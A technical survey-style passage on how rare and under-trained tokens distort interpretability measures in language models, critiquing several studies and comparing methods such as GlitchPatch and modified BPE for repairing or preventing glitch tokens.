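Dot products scale with vector length, so an unrelated rare token can score higher on a feature than a related token with a shorter vector. This can happen in GPT-2, where many of the longest output vectors belong to rare tokens.

Cosine similarity ignores length, but a shared direction can distort it. Suppose two token vectors each consist of a common vector of length 3 and a part of their own of length 1, with all three parts at right angles. Their dot product is $3^2 = 9$ and each has length $\sqrt{3^2+1^2} = \sqrt{10}$, so their cosine similarity is

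$$\frac{9}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.9$$

Removing the common vector lowers the two tokens' similarity from 0.9 to 0. A researcher who saw only the 0.9 might conclude that the tokens have related meanings.

Subtracting the centroid removes the common vector if every token contains it, but hardly helps if only a small group does. Suppose the group makes up 1% of the vocabulary and the other tokens average zero. The centroid then contains only 1% of the common vector, so subtracting it reduces the common vector's length from 3 to 2.97, and the similarity between tokens in the group is still 0.90. Unseen tokens can form a group like this because training pushes their output vectors in nearly the same direction.

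| Measure | Effect of a long vector | Effect of a vector added to all tokens | Effect of a vector added to rare tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with a direction | Tends to put the token at the top or bottom | None on the order | Moves rare tokens up or down together |
| Cosine similarity | None | Can change the order | Makes rare tokens look alike |
| Euclidean distance between tokens | Keeps the token away from most others | None | Changes distances between rare and other tokens |

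Multiplying the output matrix by a feature's direction can also rank rare tokens too high, because the feature lacks the component along the average direction that real hidden states contain. Suppose every hidden state has a component of 5 along the average direction, and a feature adds 2 along another direction. A rare token's output vector has components of −3 and 1 along these two directions, and an ordinary token's has 0 and 0.8. With the feature active, the rare token's logit is −15 + 2 = −13 and the ordinary token's is 1.6. Multiplying the output matrix by the feature direction alone gives scores of 1 and 0.8, so the rare token ranks first even though the model would almost never produce it.

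### Rare tokens in early layers

The logit lens is least reliable in a model's early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) compared it with the tuned lens, which applies a learned linear map to the hidden state and adds a learned constant vector before decoding it. Researchers fit a separate map for each layer so that the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible.

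In the early layers, the logit lens's top token was usually outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. With the tuned lens, however, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B were among the ten most frequent, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the logit lens fails to decode early layers and that rare tokens dominate because there are so many of them. The numbers fit this explanation, since a token picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would be outside the 1,000 most frequent about 98% of the time. The results also don't point to under-trained tokens in particular, because most ordinary nouns and verbs are outside the top 1,000 too.

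The tuned lens may err in the other direction, because its constant vector can favour frequent tokens whatever the hidden state contains. Gupta and colleagues defend the method by showing that its average probability for each token matches the final layer's, but this is weak evidence because the lens is fitted to produce that match. A better test was to fit a lens with the token "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers.

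*Sparse Readout Prism* points out that the text used to fit a lens can also affect which tokens the lens predicts. A lens fitted to text without a given rare token could therefore fail to show that token even when the model is about to produce it.

### Naming groups of tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins grouped token embeddings with k-means and labelled each group with the token nearest its centre. Some labels were misleading because the nearest token was a glitch token. Many of the groups still made sense, so this doesn't undermine their conclusion that related tokens have nearby embeddings. Choosing the nearest token from within the group, instead of from the whole vocabulary, would have avoided most of the misleading labels.

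Rare tokens could change the conclusion of Miyashita's *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, which applies singular value decomposition to the output matrices of three models. This method finds the directions along which the token vectors have the largest components. Each direction's singular value measures the total size of those components over the whole vocabulary. The paper lists the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the top 30 directions.

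The first singular direction of Gemma-2-2B's output matrix has a singular value of 409.66, compared with 107.16 for the second. Its top tokens are words with the long s, such as "myſelf", "itſelf" and "Monſieur", and their average pairwise cosine similarity is 0.89. Miyashita concluded that Gemma's training data contained many old books and that these had a dominant influence on the matrix.

Neither number is good evidence for this. If all 256,000 tokens had the same component along the first direction, a component of just 0.81 would produce a singular value of about 410. The matrix was not centred, so the first direction may mainly reflect a shift common to the whole vocabulary. The long-s words would then top the list because they have the largest components along this direction, not because they caused it. The similarity of 0.89 is almost the same as in the example above, where the tokens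 had nothing in common except the shared vector.

The long-s words may be under-trained in Gemma-2-2B. Land and Bartolo found many tokens with the long s, including the German " müſſen", among the under-trained tokens of the first Gemma models. This is only indirect evidence because Gemma-2-2B is a different model, although its vocabulary also has 256,000 tokens.

The old-book explanation remains possible. The long-s tokens show that the tokenizer's training data contained text from old books. If the model's training data did too, these words would occur in similar contexts, which could give them similar vectors.

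The sign of the direction could help decide between the explanations. Singular value decomposition leaves the sign arbitrary, so the tokens with the highest scores could come from either end of the axis. Miyashita reads the listed tokens as the ones that the model selects most readily. If Gemma's hidden states usually point the other way, the listed tokens are among those it is least likely to produce, as one would expect of under-trained tokens. The dot product of the direction with the average hidden state would show which way the hidden states usually point.

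Miyashita distinguishes these supposedly over-represented words from under-trained tokens. To find the under-trained tokens, he uses a score that mostly measures vector length and flags tokens more than two standard deviations below the mean. The rule flagged 2.17% of Gemma's tokens, but about 2.3% of values in a normal distribution lie that far below the mean even if none is unusual. The lowest-scoring tokens, such as control characters, are plausible candidates, but the rule would miss under-trained tokens with long vectors.

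The claim that ethically troubling words were over-represented in Qwen2.5-1.5B's training data has a similar weakness. Miyashita infers this from singular values and doesn't count tokens. The words may well have been frequent, but a high position on these lists doesn't show that they were.

### Prompts made of rare tokens

Some researchers search automatically for prompts that produce a chosen output, and the results often look like gibberish. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) searched for prompts that produce nearly the same continuations as ordinary sentences. For two models whose training data they had, Pythia-1.4B and a small model trained on children's stories, the optimized prompts used rarer tokens than the ordinary sentences did.

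Melamed and colleagues suggest that these tokens may be under-trained and give the search a stronger signal. Their story model casts doubt on this as a full explanation. Its vocabulary consists of whole words from its own training text, so it should have few or no tokens that never occurred in training, yet its optimized prompts still used rarer words. Most entries in any vocabulary are rare, so a search over the whole vocabulary will probably pick many rare ones even without a preference for them. Comparing the prompts with tokens drawn at random from the same candidates would test this.

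Many of the rare tokens also seem to do very little. One optimized prompt for the story model begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw". Removing its final full stop changed the model's output the most, with a score of 16.23, followed by removing "Bee" at 2.75 and "dancers" at 0.74. A researcher who tried to explain the prompt from its strange words would mostly be studying tokens that have little effect on the output.

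Some developers try to keep glitch tokens out of such searches. vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, the documentation for a prompt-search tool, describes a filter that excludes tokens whose vector length is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Its own tests give little support for using length this way, since tokens with short vectors did not behave abnormally more often than random tokens. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 0.3% of the 2,000 tokens with the shortest vectors behaved abnormally, as did 0.3% of 2,000 random tokens. In the 1.5B model, the figures were 0.3% and 0.6%. Each group contained only 6 to 12 abnormal tokens, too few to measure a small difference.

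### Irregular neighbourhoods

Rare tokens are an obvious possible explanation for a result in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025). Many methods assume that token vectors lie on a smooth surface, or manifold. On a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ of a given point grows roughly as $r^d$, so plotting it on logarithmic axes gives a roughly straight line with slope $d$. Robinson and colleagues counted each token's neighbours at increasing distances and looked for abrupt changes in the slope.

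"Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis" tested whether the embeddings around each token lie on a smooth surface, and rejected that hypothesis at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 33 in Llemma 7B, 40 in Mistral 7B and 54 in Pythia 6.9B. The paper attributes some of the irregularities to words with several meanings. It also predicts that prompts containing any of the tokens it identified will give less stable answers, but leaves testing this to future experiments.

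Most of the 68 GPT-2 tokens are ordinary words or fragments, such as " laughable", " donor" and "chemist". None is on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of glitch tokens, so the result isn't simply a rediscovery of glitch tokens.

Under-trained tokens could still affect the measurements for other tokens. A tight group of them lies at almost the same distance from any given ordinary token, so the whole group enters the count of neighbours almost at once as the distance grows. If 50 neighbours lie within a distance of 3.9 and a group of 100 lies between 3.9 and 4.0, the count triples between those two distances. This is worth checking because Quemy found that short vectors inflate dimension estimates. Repeating the test without under-trained tokens would show whether they affect the results.

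Rare tokens may matter more for another of Robinson and colleagues' conclusions, that Llemma and Pythia are sensitive to the layout of text. They infer this because tokens with unusually low dimension estimates in these models often contained whitespace or non-printing characters. But such characters are common among under-trained tokens, so poor training could also explain the low estimates.

The number of irregular tokens should also be interpreted cautiously. At the p-value threshold of 0.001, without a correction for testing every token, chance would produce about 50 rejections each in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 in each of the other two models, close to the numbers found. Robinson and colleagues say their smallest p-values account for multiple tests, and those values would stay below 0.01 even after a further correction. The evidence is much weaker for tokens just under the threshold.

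### When an odd token is a real clue

Researchers shouldn't simply delete strange tokens from their lists. Rumbelow and Watkins wouldn't have found the glitch tokens if they had filtered out everything that looked irrelevant. Those tokens were little help in understanding the groups they seemed to label, but they exposed a fault in the models.

Miyashita's score for under-trained tokens also led him to a real glitch token in gpt-oss-120b. The token, "植物百科通", scored low and was already known to Japanese users. He found it using only the model's weights.

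A list of rare tokens can be an accurate description of a direction. A model must somehow give unseen tokens low logits, and a direction that does this will have those tokens at one end. The right label for such a direction would be "tokens that the model should never produce", even if the tokens seem to share a topic. The long-s direction in Gemma might be an example.

### Checks for researchers

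The most direct check is to count how often each listed token occurred in the training data, which researchers can do for models with published data, such as OLMo and Pythia. For other models, they can use counts from similar public text, but these may be badly wrong for the tokens that matter most, since a string can be common in one collection and absent from another.

Researchers can also record each token's vector length and how many other lists it appears on. With a top-20 list for each of 10,000 features and a vocabulary of 50,000, a token appears on four lists on average. A token that appears on hundreds is probably a hub, and researchers can learn little about any one feature from it.

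Centring and scaling the output vectors reduce the effects of a shared shift and of vector length. To find the tokens associated with an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between positions), Yamagiwa and colleagues subtract the centroid from every output vector and scale the result to length 1. They found that scaling reduced the influence of tokens that were hard to interpret. The resulting scores, however, are no longer logits. A vector's length affects its token's logit, so the scaled list is better for finding related tokens than for predicting what the model will write.

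Centring doesn't remove a direction shared only by rare tokens, so researchers also need to compare the tokens they are studying with other rare tokens. For Gemma's long-s words, they could measure the average similarity among equally rare tokens from unrelated sources, and between the long-s words and unused placeholders. If the long-s words are as similar to the placeholders as to each other, the similarity among the long-s words isn't evidence of a shared historical style.

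Researchers can check how much a conclusion depends on known under-trained tokens by repeating the analysis without them. The tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed are a good starting list, but the strict threshold they used leaves out some tokens that still cause errors. It is best to report the results with and without the excluded tokens, because a filter can hide a real finding.

None of these checks shows that the model uses a direction in the way its token list suggests. To show that, researchers have to change the model's internal state and observe its output. Gupta and colleagues did this to test a claim, based on the tuned lens, that a model first gathers the possible answers to a question and then chooses between them. They took hidden states from a prompt about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted them at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice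 question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when the swap was in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when the swap was in a late layer.

This confirmed the two stages without relying on the lens. In three of the four models, the lens also predicted the layer where the change occurs. It failed for Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an allowed answer, ranked among the top tokens.

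The same approach can test a feature with rare tokens at the top of its list, by adding the feature to hidden states from ordinary text. In the earlier example, this would raise the rare token's logit from −15 to −13. Its odds against a token with an unchanged logit would increase about sevenfold, but the model would still almost never write it. The ordinary token's logit would rise from 0 to 1.6, which could visibly change the text.

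## Repairing and preventing glitch tokens

Developers can repair a glitch token in a finished model by correcting the model's internal values, editing the token's embedding, adding a small trained module, or giving the model different tokens for the same text. All four repairs start from a list of known glitch tokens. For a new model, a better tokenizer can keep many under-trained tokens out of the vocabulary.

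### Repairs inside the model

GlitchProber corrects values in the MLP layers while the model runs. Zhang and colleagues recorded these values for a random tenth of the normal tokens and looked for two groups of neurons (individual positions in the MLP), those with a value above 1 for over 99% of the tokens and those with a value that was never above 1. When the model reads a glitch token, the tool adds a constant to the first group's values and divides the second group's by another constant. It skips the layers closest to the output because correcting them made the repair less effective.

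This repaired an average of 50.06% of glitch tokens across five models. The constants are the same for every glitch token, so they can't supply a spelling or meaning that a token's vector lacks. The repaired tokens must already have carried enough information for the model to recognise them.

The correction also lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 45.3% to 41.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 repetition exercises lowered it to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

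Tang and colleagues designed GlitchEdit to need no training. It changes the embedding matrix once, so it adds no work when the model runs. It mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours, tries different proportions, and keeps an edit only if the token then behaves correctly. If the model is untied and the token never appeared in its training data, the token's neighbours are largely random, so mixing is unlikely to give it the right meaning. In a tied model, the edit also changes the token's output embedding, which changes its logit in every context.

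GlitchCleaner does involve training. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, add a low-rank correction (LoRA) to two weight matrices in each of the later MLP layers. A matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow trained matrices, $r = 4$ is their shared inner dimension and $\alpha = 4$ is a scaling factor. The gate $\lambda$ is 1 if the prompt contains a listed glitch token and 0 otherwise, so other prompts go through the original model. Fan and colleagues trained the module on requests to repeat glitch tokens, paired with the correct replies.

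They report repairing an average of 86.88% of glitch tokens in the same five models. Llama 2 7B slowed only from 66.3 to 62.8 tokens per second, and average benchmark scores hardly changed. However, an open gate affects the whole prompt, not just the glitch token. Gemma 2B's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 11.0% to 9.3%, presumably because some of the problems contained listed tokens.

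### Why deleting merge rules backfires

If BPE builds a glitch token by merging two smaller tokens, the obvious repair is to delete that merge so that the model receives the two smaller tokens instead. Tang and colleagues tried this on every glitch token in two models before they developed GlitchPatch.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens repaired | 36.8% | 40.7% |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.7% | 6.5% |
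| Glitch tokens in the vocabulary, before | 17.2% | 11.9% |
| Glitch tokens in the vocabulary, after | 18.9% | 12.7% |

In Llama, the deletions repaired about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300. The broken ones were longer tokens that BPE builds from glitch tokens. In Qwen, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but BPE builds the normal token "Infrastructure" from it. Without the merge that forms "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails the tests on it.

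Deleting more of the merges that lead to each glitch token broke even more normal tokens and didn't reliably repair more glitch tokens. In Llama, the share of glitch tokens repaired fell from 36.8% to 33.1% when the deletions went one level deeper, then rose to 37.8% at two levels deeper, while in Qwen it rose and then fell.

### How GlitchPatch chooses another split

GlitchPatch edits the tokenizer's output and leaves the tokenizer unchanged. The tokenizer applies all its merges as usual, so "Infrastructure" still becomes one token. If "rastructure" remains as a separate token after merging, GlitchPatch uses a precomputed table to replace it with normal tokens that spell the same text.

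To prepare the table, GlitchPatch links two positions between a token's bytes whenever a normal token spells the text between them. Every path along these links from the start of the token to its end is a possible split. The paths can use normal tokens from the whole vocabulary, including those that play no part in building the glitch token. When Tang and colleagues allowed only splits from the token's own merge history, the share of glitch tokens repaired in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.5% to 73.8%.

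Many tokens have dozens of routes, so GlitchPatch estimates which are promising from how often the model fails on each piece and each neighbouring pair of pieces. It tests up to eight. A split must pass one repetition, one spelling and one counting prompt. GlitchPatch then compares it with the original token on 12 more prompts, which include spelling the string backwards and picking it from a list. The score is

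$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

Here $m_+$ is the number of prompts the original token passes, $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of failures the split corrects, $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number of successes it breaks, and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens it adds.

Suppose the original token passes six prompts. A split into two tokens that corrects five failures but fails one prompt that the original passed scores about 0.08. A split into three tokens that corrects four failures and causes no new ones scores about 0.33, so GlitchPatch ranks it higher. The best split must score above 0.05 and then pass four more prompts. If it fails any of them, GlitchPatch keeps the original token and doesn't try the second-best split.

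The formula is undefined if the original token passes none of the 12 prompts, and GlitchPatch leaves such tokens unrepaired. These are arguably the worst glitch tokens, but they make up only about 0.1% of the list for Qwen3.8-27B.

### Results on ten models

GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens in ten models, reducing their average share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. Tang and colleagues also ran the three earlier repairs on the same tokens. These are the percentages repaired in six of the models, with the average for all ten.

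| Model | GlitchProber | GlitchEdit | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3 | 59.2 | 68.1 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.0 | 65.0 | 78.5 | 91.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.3 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36.2 | 66.4 | 81.3 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27.0 | 60.5 | 74.0 | 87.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 21.0 | 53.0 | 67.5 | 81.5 |
| Average of ten | 24.6 | 58.4 | 70.7 | 85.1 |

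GlitchPatch made no normal token worse because normal tokens aren't in its table, so a test of a normal token gives the model exactly the same input as before. This is only a small practical advantage, since the other repairs broke few normal tokens. Across the ten models, GlitchCleaner broke 713 of about 1.6 million, GlitchProber 382 and GlitchEdit 182.

The large gain comes from choosing a split for each token separately. Always undoing the last merge repaired only 38% to 44% of glitch tokens in three models. Splitting every token into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54%, even though this should make spelling and counting easier.

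The final tests are worded differently from the search prompts but require the same three skills, which favours a method that selects splits by those skills. The higher accuracy on practical tasks, such as answering questions and copying sentences, is better evidence that the repair is useful.

In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 of the 29,451 glitch tokens (5%) have no alternative split. Most of these are single bytes or very short tokens. A single byte can't be divided, and a two-byte token can only be split into its two bytes, which GlitchPatch can't use if either is also a glitch token. GlitchPatch succeeded more often when a token had more alternative splits, repairing 85.4% of tokens with one to three and 98.7% of those with more than 50. Another 7.5% of Qwen's glitch tokens had an alternative split but stayed unrepaired, mostly because the best one brought too little improvement.

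Preparing GlitchPatch's table took 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors, with an average of 0.89 hours. The averages for other methods were 2.19 hours for GlitchProber, 4.28 for GlitchEdit and 10.41 for GlitchCleaner. These times do not appear to include finding the glitch tokens. When one request in ten contained a token from the table, GlitchPatch slowed the model by less than 0.1% on average.

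Developers must rebuild the table whenever they change the tokenizer or the model's weights. GlitchPatch also edits only the input, so it doesn't help the model produce a glitch token, and any glitch token the model does write enters the context unrepaired.

### Why the repair rates disagree

GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner did much better in their developers' own tests than in the later comparison.

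| | Developers' tests | Comparison by Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, with up to 8 billion parameters | Ten, with up to 70 billion |
| A glitch token is one that fails | Repetition | Repetition, spelling or counting |
| Repaired by GlitchProber | 50.06% | 24.63% |
| Repaired by GlitchCleaner | 86.88% | 70.73% |

The choice of models can't explain the whole gap. In a further test on newer models, Fan and colleagues repaired 95.09% of the glitch tokens they found in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, while Tang and colleagues repaired 68.07% with GlitchCleaner on the same model.

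The broader definition doesn't seem to explain it either. When Tang and colleagues counted only tokens that fail repetition, the averages were slightly lower still, at 22.9% for GlitchProber and 68.3% for GlitchCleaner.

The most likely reason for GlitchCleaner's 86.88% result is that Fan and colleagues trained and tested the module on the same tokens with the same prompt. In Llama 2 7B, the module has about 1.2 million trained parameters for 4,743 glitch tokens, or roughly 250 per token. It could have memorised many of the answers, or learned to copy whatever token appears in that prompt. Testing it on glitch tokens left out of its training, and with new prompts, would show how much of the result generalises.

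Fan and colleagues' list of glitch tokens for Llama 2 7B is also about a quarter shorter than Zhang's, because they excluded 229 tokens they considered unsuitable for testing and used a prompt that supplied the start of the answer. If many of the extra tokens on Zhang's list failed only because of how the model phrased its answer, a small adjustment could be enough to correct them.

Fan and colleagues took GlitchProber's repair rates from the original work instead of running it on their own lists of tokens. They then multiplied those rates by the lengths of their lists to get the numbers of repaired tokens they report for it. The gap of over 30 points they report between the two methods therefore wasn't measured on the same tokens.

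The later comparison uses the same tokens for every method, so it is the better guide to their ranking. But the developers of GlitchPatch ran it, and their versions of the rival tools may not match the originals. They estimated GlitchProber's corrections from 2,000 reference tokens, far fewer than a tenth of these large vocabularies. GlitchCleaner broke 713 normal tokens in their tests, which shouldn't happen if its gate stays closed for prompts without a glitch token. Speed estimates also depend on the implementation. GlitchProber slowed models by about 9% in this comparison, but a simple version that Fan and colleagues wrote slowed them by 82%.

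### Matching the tokenizer to the training data

The most basic precaution for a new model is to build the tokenizer from a sample of the model's training text, after all filtering and cleaning. The many under-trained tokens in OLMo v1.7, which uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer, suggest how much this can matter. Before training begins, developers can also encode a large sample of the final training text and count how often each token occurs. This takes little compute and lets them find and remove nearly useless entries.

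The tokenizer's training text and the model's training text should go through the same conversions. *MUTANT* removes duplicate pages, filters out text in the wrong script and applies NFKC, a Unicode standard that merges different forms of the same character. NFKC turns the long s into an ordinary s, so a tokenizer trained on the converted text would never create Gemma's token " müſſen". If the model's input is converted too, however, the model can no longer tell the two spellings apart. *MUTANT* doesn't measure how much these steps reduce under-trained tokens.

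### Limiting what one source can contribute

Matching the data doesn't stop one repetitive project from filling the vocabulary with its own names. Chizhov and colleagues therefore changed how BPE chooses the next merge. Ordinary BPE picks the pair with the highest frequency $F$. Their best version picks the pair with the highest value of

$$F \cdot \log R \cdot L$$

where $R$ is the number of code repositories that contain the pair and $L$ is the number of programming languages.

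A pair that occurs 10,000 times in a single repository scores zero, because the logarithm of the repository count, 1, is zero. A pair that occurs 900 times across 300 repositories and five languages scores about 25,700. Another version keeps the ordinary ranking but skips pairs found in fewer than four languages.

Chizhov and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters for each tokenizer and ran Land and Bartolo's test on the 646 most suspicious tokens. All the vocabularies had 32,768 entries.

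| How BPE chooses merges | Confirmed under-trained | Entries used in new code | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ (ordinary BPE) | 640 | 29,240 | 3.623 |
| $F$, skipping pairs in fewer than four languages | 52 | 31,416 | 3.623 |
| $F \cdot \log R$ | 72 | 31,066 | 3.643 |
| $F \cdot \log R \cdot L$ | 44 | 31,567 | 3.642 |

The best version cut the number of confirmed tokens by 93%. The absolute reduction is probably larger than the table shows, because ordinary BPE failed on nearly every token tested and so must have had others beyond the cut-off. The new tokenizers compress code at least as well as the old one and encode it by the same procedure, so the improvement adds no computation when the model runs. The differences among the three new versions are small and come from single training runs.

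The reduction might be smaller in a commercial model, whose tokenizer would be trained on far more files. The test models were also trained on only 15.7 billion tokens.

Chizhov and colleagues suggest applying the method to ordinary text by replacing repositories with documents or collections and dropping the factor for languages. They haven't tested this, and the result would depend on what counts as one source. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" appears in many sources if each Reddit page counts separately, but it scores close to zero if the whole counting forum is one source. Limits of this kind would be less effective against the Chinese gambling phrases in o200k, because spammers plant them on many unrelated websites.

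### Removing leftover fragments

The under-trained tokens that remained in Chizhov's best model are mostly pieces of common words, such as "OOLEAN" from "BOOLEAN" and "trieve" from "retrieve". Many repositories contain them, so a limit on sources can't remove them. BPE can't simply drop them either. Deleting "at" from the toy vocabulary would make "cat" and "hat" impossible to build, just as deleting "rastructure" broke "Infrastructure".

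PickyBPE and Scaffold-BPE remove fragments while they build the vocabulary, but they need a different encoding procedure because the tokenizer must still build the longer tokens without leaving the fragments in the encoded text. In Chizhov's tests on code, PickyBPE compressed text about as well as ordinary BPE (3.61 bytes per token against 3.62) but took over 100 times as long to encode it. Much of that slowdown comes from the implementation. The tests didn't measure how many under-trained tokens PickyBPE leaves.

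Purason and colleagues shrink an existing vocabulary without changing the standard tokenization procedure. They remove only "leaf" tokens, which no other token is built from, starting with the rarest in a sample of text. Removing a token may turn its parts into leaves, which can then be removed too. They removed 80,000 of the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B without a noticeable loss on English and Estonian tasks. The model would handle other languages less efficiently, so the method suits models with a narrow purpose. It also can't remove a fragment like "at" while "cat" stays in the vocabulary.

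### Multi-word tokens and added vocabulary

Another way to avoid rare word pieces at the end of a vocabulary is to fill those places with common word sequences, such as "in the morning". This method left fewer suspicious vectors in the *MUTANT* comparison, although its developers didn't test whether the model could repeat the tokens.

Multi-word tokens can also cause problems. *MUTANT* forbids merges across sentence boundaries because they made the model's writing unstable. Multi-word tokens may also suit code less well, because a long repeated phrase in code often comes from a single project. Chizhov and colleagues warn that these tokens could worsen overfitting to individual projects. In their tests, BoundlessBPE, a multi-word method, compressed code slightly less well than ordinary BPE and left about as many vocabulary entries unused.

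When developers extend an existing vocabulary, continuing the original merges avoids unreachable tokens. Purason and colleagues found that it also shortens the encoded text. With 32,000 tokens added to Qwen2.5, the usual method encoded text into 9.6% more tokens than theirs on average across 70 languages. Adding more tokens left a larger share of them unused. With their method, 0.1% of the new tokens went unused in 10,000 documents when they added 4,000, and 2.0% went unused when they added 16,000.

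Purason and colleagues adapted two Llama 3.2 models to Estonian, using both the usual way of extending the vocabulary and a better one. The two methods gave similar scores on translation and other tasks, but the embeddings showed more signs of under-training with the usual method. In both cases, each new token started with the average embedding of the pieces that the old tokenizer would have used. Unlike a random vector, this average gives a token that is rare in the new training text some information about its parts.

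### What changes to training can and can't repair

Most of the training remedies in earlier sections act on output embeddings. Gradient gating keeps rare tokens' vectors from crowding together, Coupled Adam and centring reduce the common shift, and a larger $\epsilon$ limits the damage that further training does to tokens absent from its data. These remedies can improve predictions, stabilise training or reduce forgetting, but they can't teach a model the meaning of a token it has never read. The model can learn that only from text that contains the token.

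BPE-dropout can give some of these tokens more exposure. It randomly skips merges during training, so the model sometimes reads "cat" as "c" and "at" and learns from both pieces. This should help with leftover fragments of longer tokens, and Tang and colleagues note that it makes models more robust to unusual splits. It can't help with a username or product code that never occurs in the training text, because there is nothing to split. Developers have to keep such a token out of the vocabulary or add text that contains it.
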